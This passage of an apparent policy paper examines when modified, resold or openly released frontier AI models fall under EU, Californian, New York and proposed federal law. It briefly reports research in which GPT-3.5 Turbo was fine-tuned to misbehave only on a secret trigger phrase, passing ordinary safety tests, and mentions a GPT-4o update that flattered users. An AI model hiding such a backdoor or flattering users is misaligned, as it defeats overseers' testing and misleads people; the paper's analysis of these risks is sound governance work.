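An outside assessor would find this test hard to repeat because it would require the model's weights, a large computing budget and people who know how to train frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's access clause does not expressly mention weights. The assessor might instead have to review the developer's own attempt and judge whether the developer tried hard enough.

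### Hosted and downloaded models

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service has more chances to catch a problem, because it does the training itself and keeps the altered weights. It can screen the training examples, mix in some of its own, test the altered model, and keep its filters running. *Surgery* (2026), a study of defences for such services, treats the provider as wholly responsible for the safety of the result.

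Each of these checks is useful but incomplete. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. But it flagged none of the ten obedience examples, which contained nothing harmful. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that screening also does little about ordinary data that happens to weaken refusals.

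Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data helped more. With 100 of them added to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer 23% of the time instead of 92%, though this was still more than ten times its rate before fine-tuning.

Testing the altered model is the most direct check and should catch most accidental damage, but it is less effective against a customer who expects the test. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request included a secret phrase. On the ordinary test, 4.2% of its answers got the worst score, close enough to the original model's 1.8% that a busy reviewer might have approved it. When the phrase was added, 63.3% of its answers got the worst score.

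Thorough re-testing would also have to be automatic. A tester needs about 3,000 clean trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, so a host with 10,000 customised models would need 30 million. A developer will probably run a short test on most models and reserve the long one for customers or changes that look risky, regardless of which changes legally require a new assessment. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* notes that when a model fails a test, the developer may not know which training examples caused the damage. But the developer can refuse to run the model, which is usually the better remedy.

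None of these checks is available for downloaded weights, and the person who modifies them may not know that the change affected safety. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

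Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, for example by offering it to a limited group or through hosted fine-tuning before publishing the weights. The developer could then see how people try to modify the model while it can still withhold the weights. This should reveal common accidents, such as refusals weakening after fine-tuning on a popular kind of business data. It is less likely to reveal attackers who are willing to wait until the weights are published.

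## When does a changed model need a new assessment?

Requiring a full assessment after every change to a model would be impractical, because developers adjust filters and instructions constantly and one host may run thousands of customised versions. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which changes require a new assessment. They have tried using computing power, purpose and the way a developer offers the model as criteria.

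Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a drug company then fine-tunes it with another 10^24 so that it answers biologists' questions more freely. The company checks that the model has become more useful, but not whether it still refuses dangerous requests, and the fine-tuning has removed most of the refusals. If a chip costs $3 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (both illustrative figures), the fine-tuning costs about $2 million. That is a big project for a customer, but it uses only a third of 1% as many operations as the original training.

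### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone modifies it, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the "provider" of a new one, with a developer's legal duties, only if it significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission judges this case by case. But it generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

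For the drug company, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and it used 1% of that. Reaching the threshold would have cost about $200 million. This threshold is ten times the 10^25 operations the Act sets as its threshold for systemic risk, so a company could add several times that much training compute without triggering the presumption.

The line drops sharply if the drug company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the developer used. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that, for a model with systemic risk, the line is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The drug company has used 30% of that. If it had used 5 × 10^24, it would be over the line if it lacked the developer's figure but far below it if it had the figure, even though the model would be equally dangerous.

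For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, which would cost about $70,000 at the same prices. A university could exceed that threshold by training a small model to write better Welsh.

The drug company might still count as a provider under the broader test of significance. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes two clear cases. A company stays outside the rules if its fine-tuning is well below the one-third threshold and does not materially alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It becomes a provider if its training exceeds the threshold and also materially changes the model's generality or raises concerns about systemic risk. The drug company fits neither case, because it used little computing power but may have raised the risk a lot. The Commission could probably still treat it as a provider, since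 the threshold only creates a presumption. But a company that checks only the threshold will conclude that it doesn't need to do anything.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if the original model poses systemic risk, anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, but has to document only their own modification.

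The rules differ for the original developer. Its own later training is always part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Under the preliminary guidelines, by contrast, a developer's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The drug company's fine-tuning would have used about 300 times that threshold if the developer had done it.

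Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026. This is more likely a misprint than a sign of a revision, because law firms were already describing the one-third rule in summer 2025.

### A change of purpose

The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. These systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

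CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Changes that the provider foresaw or planned for in the first assessment do not count. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which both supported or contributed to the project behind the paper.

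In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial change. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might use the system for every job it advertises, or retrain it on the past year's applications. It might also use the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without altering any code or training data.

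A purpose test can also cover a change that involves no training. If a company builds a recruitment tool by sending CVs to a general-purpose chatbot with a prompt, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear what happens when someone in HR asks the office chatbot to compare two candidates. An AI agent with access to a company's systems might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

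This rule probably would not apply to the drug company, because helping biologists with research is not one of the Act's listed high-risk purposes. Whether the rule applies depends on what a system is sold to do, and research assistants are not sold for making weapons.

The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to Mondaq, systems already in service by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, even when a redesign would make them safer.

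### Whose computing counts in the US

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). If the drug company offers its version to customers, it may be deploying such a model. But the requirement applies only if the company is a frontier developer, meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

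Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the computing count as cumulative, covering both initial training and later fine-tuning. The law applies to the drug company if it has to add the original developer's computing to its own, for a total of 3.01 × 10^26 operations, but not if only its own computing counts, since that is 1% of the threshold.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 treats a frontier developer as "large" once its annual revenue passes $500 million, including revenue unrelated to AI. On the broader reading, a big drug company would also have to write and publish a safety framework.

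Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a critical post written before the bill passed, takes the narrower view. It points out that the definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing. A reader disagreed in the comments, quoting a clause that counts "the original training run" along with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The clause does not specify whose original run counts.

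The narrower reading seems more likely to be right. It gives the clause an obvious purpose, which is to stop a developer from splitting its training into two runs to keep each below the threshold. On the broader reading, a student who spent a few dollars fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model would become a frontier developer, which legislators presumably did not intend. But under the narrower reading, a company that modifies someone else's frontier model owes no report until it has used more than 10^26 operations of its own.

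The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same clause and therefore the same ambiguity. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary refers to "the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification" without specifying who must have done the training. The drug company's version might even be a frontier model although the company is not a frontier developer. The company would then not have to report on it, because that duty falls on the model's frontier developer.

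Even on the broader reading, the drug company might truthfully list no assessments in its transparency report. The report would have to list each assessment of catastrophic risk carried out under the company's safety framework, but the company would not need a framework if it had spent too little on AI to count as a large developer.

The bill's definition of "substantial modification" is aimed mainly at the original developer. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines it as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights or adding a feature. If the developer had previously kept the model on its own servers, it would have to submit a report when it first let customers fine-tune the model or download the weights. That timing is sensible because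 the developer can still test what customers might do and decide not to give them that access. But the drug company's later fine-tuning would not require another report from the developer.

All three examples concern what users can do with the model, and none is a change to the weights alone. A developer that retrained its model and served it through the same website could argue that it had not changed how it deployed the model. The definition is also partly circular, since a change is substantial only if it requires an assessment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria that could solve both problems. Large developers would also have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

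Under the bill, the Under Secretary decides whether a very large developer must get a new outside assessment, which is separate from a transparency report, after a substantial modification.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Below that threshold, it would have remained a derivative of the original, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. The drug company's fine-tuning used about a thirtieth of that amount.

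An earlier draft from the California Legislature also covered small changes, by requiring a developer that sought an exemption because its model lacked hazardous capabilities to allow for "the possibility of posttraining modifications". The developer would have had to consider cheap fine-tuning before anyone did it, though that would have meant predicting what strangers might try.

| Rule | Test | Result for the drug company |
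|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^24 against a line of 10^26, or 3.3 × 10^24 if it cannot estimate the original figure | No presumption of a new model, but the Commission could still find a significant change |
| EU high-risk rule | Whether the purpose is on the list | Probably not covered |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26, but unclear whose computing counts | Probably no report |
| FRONTIER Act | The same count for the company; a change in deployment for the developer | Probably no report from the company; one from the developer if it newly allowed fine-tuning or downloads |
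| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^24 against a line of 3 × 10^25 | Still a derivative of the original |

None of these rules clearly requires anyone to test the model again because it has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

### Choosing a trigger

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company can work it out in advance from its bills. But dangerous changes can take very little of it. Training uses roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the 10,000-step attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered biology models took only about 10^19 operations. Training a trillion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take about 2 × 10^21, or around 1/50,000 of the EU line in the drug company's case. A regulator that lowered the line far enough to catch such an attack would also catch a huge number of harmless fine-tunes.

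The alternatives have different weaknesses.

| Trigger | Cost of applying it | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Very low | Cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals; new tools and prompts | Long training on harmless text |
| Capability | High, because someone has to test each version | Lost refusals in a model that already had the dangerous ability; abilities that testers fail to bring out | Specialist skills that only trusted users can reach |
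| Purpose | Low if the system has a stated purpose | Misuse; general-purpose models | Minor office uses |
| Safeguards | Moderate, because someone has to repeat the refusal tests | New abilities behind unchanged safeguards | Filters that have only become stricter |
| Way of deployment | Low | Retrained weights behind the same service; customers' own changes | Harmless new features |

For catastrophic risk, capability and safeguards are the best triggers because they are closest to the outcome the law is meant to control, but using only one would be a mistake. The drug company's model may have no more knowledge of viruses than before, so a capability trigger could miss the change. A safeguard trigger would catch it, but only if someone repeated the refusal tests, and the company did not know it had changed the refusals.

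The practical approach is probably to test in two stages. The company would run a short automatic test after any change to the weights, filters or tools, and would need a full assessment only if the results fell outside set limits. A computing-power threshold could remain as a backstop, so that a very large training run would trigger a full assessment whatever the short test found.

A regulator could also borrow from the EU's rules on cybersecurity. According to CERRE, draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act sets out three questions about a software update: whether it introduces new routes of attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. These questions suit AI better than a computing threshold, and honest answers would show that the drug company's model needs a new assessment. But the company would be answering them itself, and would avoid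 the cost of an assessment by answering no.

A new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. The EU's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. This could work well for a new filter, which does not change the model's weights. Skipping tests is riskier after fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the new training, as the experiments with insecure code showed.

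### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without new clearance, as long as it follows the plan.

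In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner, and to release each update only if it finds at least as many tumours as before with no more false alarms.

The EU's exception for changes foreseen in the first conformity assessment works in a similar way. CERRE observes that it lets providers choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A provider that defines it broadly will need fewer new assessments later.

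CERRE also gives an example of a problem such a plan can miss. A hospital uses one AI system to score each patient's surgical risk. A second system uses that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how readily it sounds an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But a given score no longer indicates quite the same risk as it did when the other vendors tested their systems. The ward system, which nobody has changed, may now miss a patient who is getting worse.

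For a frontier model, a plan could cover the fine-tuning that a developer offers on its own servers. It might contain the following:

- **Permitted changes.** Customers may fine-tune on screened text for stated uses, with the filters on. Looser filters and new tools need a separate assessment.
- **Tests.** After each change, the developer sends the model 3,000 dangerous requests that the customer has never seen. It also tests the model's knowledge of biology and its general behaviour.
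- **Limits.** The model must refuse every dangerous request, and its biology score may not rise by more than a set margin.
- **A fixed baseline.** The developer compares each version with the one that the assessor examined, not with the previous version, so that small increases in risk cannot build up unnoticed.
- **Failures.** If a version fails, the developer does not put it into service and tells the assessor.
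- **Notice to others.** The developer warns companies whose products depend on the model, so that they can repeat their own tests.
- **An end date.** The plan lapses after six months, or earlier if someone publishes an attack that the tests do not cover.

Under this plan, the drug company's model would almost certainly have failed the first round of refusal tests, and the developer would not have put it into service. The plan would not work for downloaded weights, because the developer no longer controls them.

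The FRONTIER Act does not mention such plans, but the Under Secretary could probably allow them when writing the criteria for substantial modifications. A change counts as substantial only if it makes a risk assessment necessary, and an assessor who had approved the plan would already have considered the change.

A plan for a frontier model would be less reliable than one for a tumour detector. The detector's manufacturer can check its software against confirmed diagnoses, while a frontier developer can only check its model against proxies. The developer might also propose a broad plan with easy tests to an IVO that depends on its fees. It would be safer to start with narrow plans that cover only changes the developer can reverse, which rules out releasing the weights.

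## Who answers for a model after it is sold, licensed or released?

A developer can follow a change-control plan only while it controls the model. Once it sells the weights, the buyer decides whether to add filters, fine-tune the model or repeat any tests. The law then has to settle whether the seller's duties pass to the buyer, stay with the seller or end. American AI laws mostly place duties on the company that trained the model, which works well as long as that company keeps it.

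### Five ways a model can change hands

| Transfer | Who holds the weights | Who can still monitor use | Who owes the duties under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the whole company | The same company, under new owners | The same company | The same company |
| Sale of the model alone | The buyer, and the seller if it keeps a copy | The buyer | The seller, up to the sale and perhaps after it; probably not the buyer |
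| Licence or resale of access | The developer or its cloud host | The developer, though a reseller may hide who the users are | The developer |
| Open release | Anyone who downloads them | Each user, for their own copy | The developer, which cannot control the copies |
| Insolvency | The bankrupt company, then whoever buys its assets | Perhaps nobody, once the staff leave | The company while it exists; probably not a buyer of its assets |

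Selling a model differs in important ways from selling the company that trained it. Someone who buys the whole company usually buys its shares, so the company still exists, with the same staff, servers and legal duties. If only the model is sold, the buyer gets a file and perhaps some documentation.

A reseller might buy access to a hosted model, add its own interface and sell the product to law firms. The developer's filters still screen every request, but they all arrive from the reseller's account. If one of the reseller's customers asks about pathogens, the developer can block the answers, but it needs the reseller's help to identify the customer.

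Under some licences, the developer does hand over the weights, for example to a bank that wants to run a model on its own machines. For safety purposes, this is close to a sale, because the bank's use of the model no longer passes through the developer's filters. The developer may still have a contractual right to inspect the bank's system or end the licence.

### New York's buyer clause

New York's RAISE Act originally addressed the sale of models directly. An early text from the New York State Senate placed duties on a "large developer", a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. If the company transferred its full intellectual property rights in a model, "including the right to resell the model", and kept none of them, the buyer became the large developer and took on those duties. *S. 6953-B*, the version that Governor Kathy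 Hochul signed in December 2025, still contained this clause.

New York came close to having an outcome-based standard that stayed enforceable after a model was resold. A buyer of full rights to a model would have inherited a large developer's duties, whatever the buyer's size and even if it had never trained a model. So would a second buyer, because the transfer clause applied to any person who transferred full rights. In the early text, those duties included an outcome-based one, which barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

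The clause had a serious weakness, because it applied only if the seller kept no rights to the model. A seller that kept the right to use the model in its own offices would have remained the responsible developer, even if the buyer ran the model for millions of customers. A buyer could have avoided the duties by having the seller keep a token right.

The clause covered every seller, but the drafters may have been trying to address only sales by universities. It came immediately after an exemption for universities, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes that exemption as covering academic research that is not later assigned to another party. Without the clause, a university could have trained a model free of the Act's duties and sold it to a company that had not trained any models.

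Hochul signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the whole original article before the Act takes effect in January 2027, so the buyer clause will never apply. The new text defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and does not mention buyers.

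Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment defines a large developer partly by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year. Revenue alone does not bring a buyer under the Act, because a company must be a frontier developer before it can be a large one. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could therefore buy a frontier model and have no obligations under the Act. The amendment keeps an exemption for academic research but does not address what happens if a university sells the resulting model.

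The amended Act drops two other protections that were in the early text. One voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to customers in exchange for access. The other required courts to disregard a corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid liability. The amended Act also expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

### What New York will learn about a sale

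The closest thing to a replacement for the buyer clause is a disclosure requirement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file with the state's new AI office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The developer must renew the statement every two years, after any material change, and "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

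The statement has to give the developer's names, offices, main owners and contact details, none of which identifies the model or its buyer. A developer that sold a model could file a statement identical to its last one if the developer's own details stayed the same. The office can fix this without new legislation, because the statement must contain whatever information the office requires. It could ask for the buyer's name, the version sold and the safeguards that went with it, though it could not use the form to make the buyer a frontier developer.

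In a memo quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul also said that if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model involved in an incident, the developer could describe the limits of its own knowledge in its report. This is reasonable, since a developer that publishes its weights may first hear of an incident from the news. But the amendment's reporting section contains no such allowance.

The omission probably makes little difference, because a report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident counts and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later. The bigger problem is that a developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", and the amendment leaves unclear whether a copy retrained by a third party is still one of them. If it isn't, there may be no one required to report, because the third party usually won't be a frontier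 developer either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build on other people's models as outside the definition.

### Three sales under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier developer in nearly the same way, as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Suppose the bill is fully in force and a very large developer's IVO considers one of the developer's models acceptably safe, mainly because of the filters on the developer's servers.

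First, the developer sells a 20-person firm the weights and all its rights to the model for $50 million. The firm has never trained a frontier model, so it does not need a safety framework, an auditor or an independent verification organization (IVO), and does not have to report incidents. It can run the model without filters or resell it, and does not have to tell the government about either.

The seller has more duties, but most apply on or before the day of the sale. It must renew its federal disclosure statement by the transfer date, although, as in New York, the statement need not mention the model or the buyer. It probably also has to publish a transparency report, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits a sale of weights well, and lists releasing weights as an example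 of a substantial modification. The seller's IVO could criticise the decision to sell, because it has to consider the risks of releasing models to third parties. But the criticism might come months later, and the IVO would have no right to enter the buyer's offices or see its records.

The seller may also have to report incidents that happen after the sale, but the text is unclear. It covers incidents involving "a frontier model of such developer". If that means a model the developer made, the seller must report any incident it learns about. If it means a model the developer owns, neither the seller nor the buyer has to report them.

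Suppose the developer transfers the model to a subsidiary it owns directly. The subsidiary is not a frontier developer, because it has trained nothing. The parent still is, and a regulator could argue fairly convincingly that a model held by a wholly owned subsidiary still belongs to the parent. The IVO could also keep asking the parent for information about the model.

The bill's definition of an affiliate makes this argument harder to make than necessary. The definition covers only companies that control each other, or come under common control, "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a company two levels down the corporate chain is an affiliate but a direct subsidiary is not. The RAISE Act avoids the problem by covering control "directly or indirectly". A court might well treat the federal wording as a drafting error, but Congress could easily correct it first.

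In the last case, a technology group buys all the shares of a start-up that has trained a frontier model. Over the past three years, the start-up had $30 million in revenue and spent $600 million on AI, too little to count as large. The group had $200 billion in revenue and spent $40 billion on AI. The start-up is still a frontier developer after the sale. If the group counts as its affiliate, oversight becomes stricter, because the start-up becomes a very large frontier developer on the first day of the next month. It then has 90 days to publish a framework and hire an IVO, assuming the bill's initial deadlines have passed.

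The group could get almost the same business by buying the start-up's weights and computers, hiring its staff and leaving an empty company behind. In American law, a buyer of assets generally does not take on the seller's liabilities, though courts make exceptions when the new business merely continues the old one. A group that already trains frontier models gains little from this structure, because its own framework has to apply to each of them. Buying assets this way matters most for buyers from outside the industry, such as an investment fund or a defence contractor.

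### Emergency orders and state laws

An emergency order is harder to escape by selling the model, because the order also binds the "successors and assigns" of the developer and its affiliates. If Commerce serves an order on 1 June and the developer sells the model on 10 June, the buyer has to obey the order and faces the same fines of up to $10 million a day.

If the developer sells the model on 1 June and the danger emerges on 10 June, the government's position is much weaker. The Secretary can restrict only "a frontier developer's" development, deployment or internal use of a model, and the buyer is not a frontier developer. The Secretary could argue that the sale was itself a deployment by the seller, and that an order against the seller binds the buyer as its assign. But a court might hesitate to enforce an order against a company that bought the model before the order was issued, especially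 since the bill gives only the frontier developer a right to an expedited hearing.

Other federal officials might still be able to act if another law gave them power over the model. The clause that makes emergency orders the exclusive federal remedy for an imminent catastrophe protects only frontier developers, so it would not cover the buyer.

States would have less freedom. The July text bars them from imposing new duties on AI developers and, for that purpose, defines a developer as an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model. A buyer that trained nothing would therefore be a developer under the bar on state duties, but not under the federal duties. New York could not bring back its buyer clause for duties on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state would have more power over a company that rented a model, because the bill lets states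 regulate firms that only deploy one. Trahan's November update may partly fix this problem if it preserves stricter state laws.

This looks more like a drafting mistake than a deliberate policy, and Congress could fix it with a better version of New York's clause. A company that acquires a frontier model's weights and the right to offer the model to others would take on the developer's duties, even if the seller kept some rights. The seller would remain responsible until the buyer had filed its own framework and, where the bill required one, hired an IVO. Some small firms might be unable to afford these duties, which would hurt competition, but a firm that cannot pay for a required assessment is a poor choice to hold the model's weights.

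### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, rather than to particular models. A company would come under the law when, for example, its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

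Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case partly on the argument that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's abilities. In September 2024, the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved by spending more computing time on each answer, and o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

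They also argue that many dangers come from what a company does rather than from any one model. A rival might steal its research secrets, or an employee might sabotage an internal safety system. A model may become dangerous while the company is still training it, before there is a finished product to regulate. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, few enough for a regulator to get to know each one well. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change quickly.

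Regulating a developer's activities as a whole works very well when the whole company is sold, because the regulator keeps supervising the same organisation and nobody has to decide whether a model is new, modified or merely renamed. This approach also gives the regulator a say over the decision to sell a model. The law can require the developer to vet buyers, just as it can require the developer to guard its secrets.

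The approach is much weaker once a small firm holds the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan can focus on a handful of companies because building a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Buying a finished system may cost far less, and downloading one costs almost nothing. The 20-person firm in the earlier example spent $50 million on a finished model and nothing on research, so it would fall below any threshold meant for frontier developers. Lawmakers could count the purchase price as AI spending, but a threshold low enough to cover this firm would also cover many ordinary software companies.

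A spending trigger can also stop covering a company that still has dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers, which resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, depend on spending over the previous 36 months. A developer that spent $5 billion a year on AI and then stopped would leave the very large tier after 13 months and the large tier after 34, even if it kept selling access to every model it had built.

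Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that company-based rules should replace all others, and resale is a good reason to combine them with rules attached to the model. The main rules could apply to large developers as companies, while whoever holds the weights could be required to keep the safeguards working, report incidents, and tell the regulator about the next sale.

### How car law divides the duties

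US vehicle safety law has dealt with resale for decades. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. The government does not approve models in advance, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some cars. The standards bind everyone who sells the car until its first sale to someone who intends to use it rather than resell it. A business that makes more than minor alterations before that sale must certify that the altered car still complies.

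After a car's first retail sale, a different rule bars manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair shops from knowingly disabling safety equipment that the standards required. The manufacturer keeps its recall duties, so it must notify owners of any safety defect it discovers and offer a repair, even if the car has changed hands several times. The repair is generally free for the first 15 years.

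Applied to AI, the rule on alterations would require a company to test a model after modifying it and before reselling it. The rule on disabling equipment would prohibit a business from deliberately removing a model's refusals. Lawmakers would need both, because the second rule would not cover a company that weakens refusals by accident, as the drug company did in the earlier example.

The comparison with cars fails on owner modifications and recalls. Federal law does not stop private owners from disabling safety equipment in their own cars. That is tolerable when the result is one dangerous car, but a person who removes a model's refusals can publish the altered weights for anyone to use. Recalls would be difficult because nobody keeps a register of people who hold a model's weights, whereas a carmaker can get owners' addresses from state registration records. Most drivers also want their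 air bags to work, but someone who plans to misuse a model has no reason to install the repair.

### Control by contract

A developer that rents out access to its model can enforce its wishes without any of these laws. SpaceX, whose AI models compete with OpenAI's, bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. OpenAI then announced on 28 August 2026 that it planned to end Cursor's access, and it proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

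A change in the customer's ownership prompted the plan. OpenAI did not need a failed test or a government order, since it decides which customers can use its models. If it had sold the weights to Cursor instead, they would have ended up with SpaceX. A contract might have required Cursor to delete them before the takeover, but OpenAI would have had to check whether Cursor had done so, and go to court if it had not.

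A good contract can still help by requiring a buyer or reseller to keep certain filters running, check who its customers are, give an assessor access and impose the same terms on the next buyer. But the developer may not want to enforce those terms against a profitable customer, and a regulator that is not a party to the contract normally can't enforce them. The developer can also use the terms purely to hurt a competitor.

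The Under Secretary could make some of these terms compulsory. The FRONTIER Act's list of topics for safety frameworks includes protecting weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer", which does not cover a sale the developer has authorised. But the list is a minimum, so the regulations could also require each framework to explain how the developer chooses buyers and what it demands of them.

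### When the developer goes bankrupt

Contracts are least reliable when the company that made them fails. The weights may be among a bankrupt developer's most valuable assets, and a bankruptcy trustee's main job is to raise money for the creditors. Suppose a model can earn $30 million a year, of which $10 million would go to filters, monitoring and outside assessments. A bidder who plans to drop these safeguards can expect to keep the full $30 million, and can therefore outbid a rival who would maintain them. American courts can often let the winner take the assets free of earlier claims, so the developer's promises about the model may not bind the new owner.

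When a developer fails, the danger starts before its model is auctioned. The people who ran the filters and answered security alerts may already have left, and someone has to keep paying to protect the weights. Other fields have rules for similar situations. A carmaker's recall duties continue after it files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. In a 1986 case about contaminated oil, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that protects the public from an identified hazard. That ruling helps only if such a law exists, and neither the RAISE Act nor the FRONTIER Act has rules on how to store or destroy a failed developer's weights.

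Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's estate would presumably have to renew the disclosure statement when it sold the model. The deadline is the date of the transfer, so the government might not learn of the sale until that day, when its best chance to intervene would be gone. If the law instead required 60 days' notice of any sale of frontier weights, the Under Secretary could order an assessment of a very large developer before the buyer took possession. If the assessment revealed an imminent danger, Commerce could then issue an emergency order that would bind the buyer.

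## Can a duty follow the model to its copies and descendants?

The government has at least one known buyer to look for after a private sale, but thousands of people may hold copies of the weights after an open release, and some will turn theirs into new models. Section 8(d)(3) of the FRONTIER Act extends an emergency order to some of these descendants.

### The derived-model clause

Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an order normally covers any model made by changing the named model's weights, including by fine-tuning, compression or merging, whenever the change took place. An order also covers a model trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations, but only if its maker developed it after Commerce served the order. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan's rewrite would change the bill's rules on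 state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build new models. None of those changes concerns the clause on which models an order covers.

However, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with one of them. It therefore doesn't bind everyone who holds a model it covers. The federal rule on court injunctions uses similar words, and courts generally don't apply it to strangers who act on their own.

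Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in April and Commerce serves an order on 1 June.

| Descendant | Does the order cover the model? | Does it bind the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor that knows of the order fine-tunes the model for the developer in July | Yes | Yes |
| A software company with no ties to the developer fine-tuned it in May and sells access | Yes | Probably not |
| An unconnected start-up trains a new model on its answers in July | Yes, if the answers were a substantial part of the training | Probably not |
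| The same start-up did so in May | No, unless an order names the new model | Probably not |

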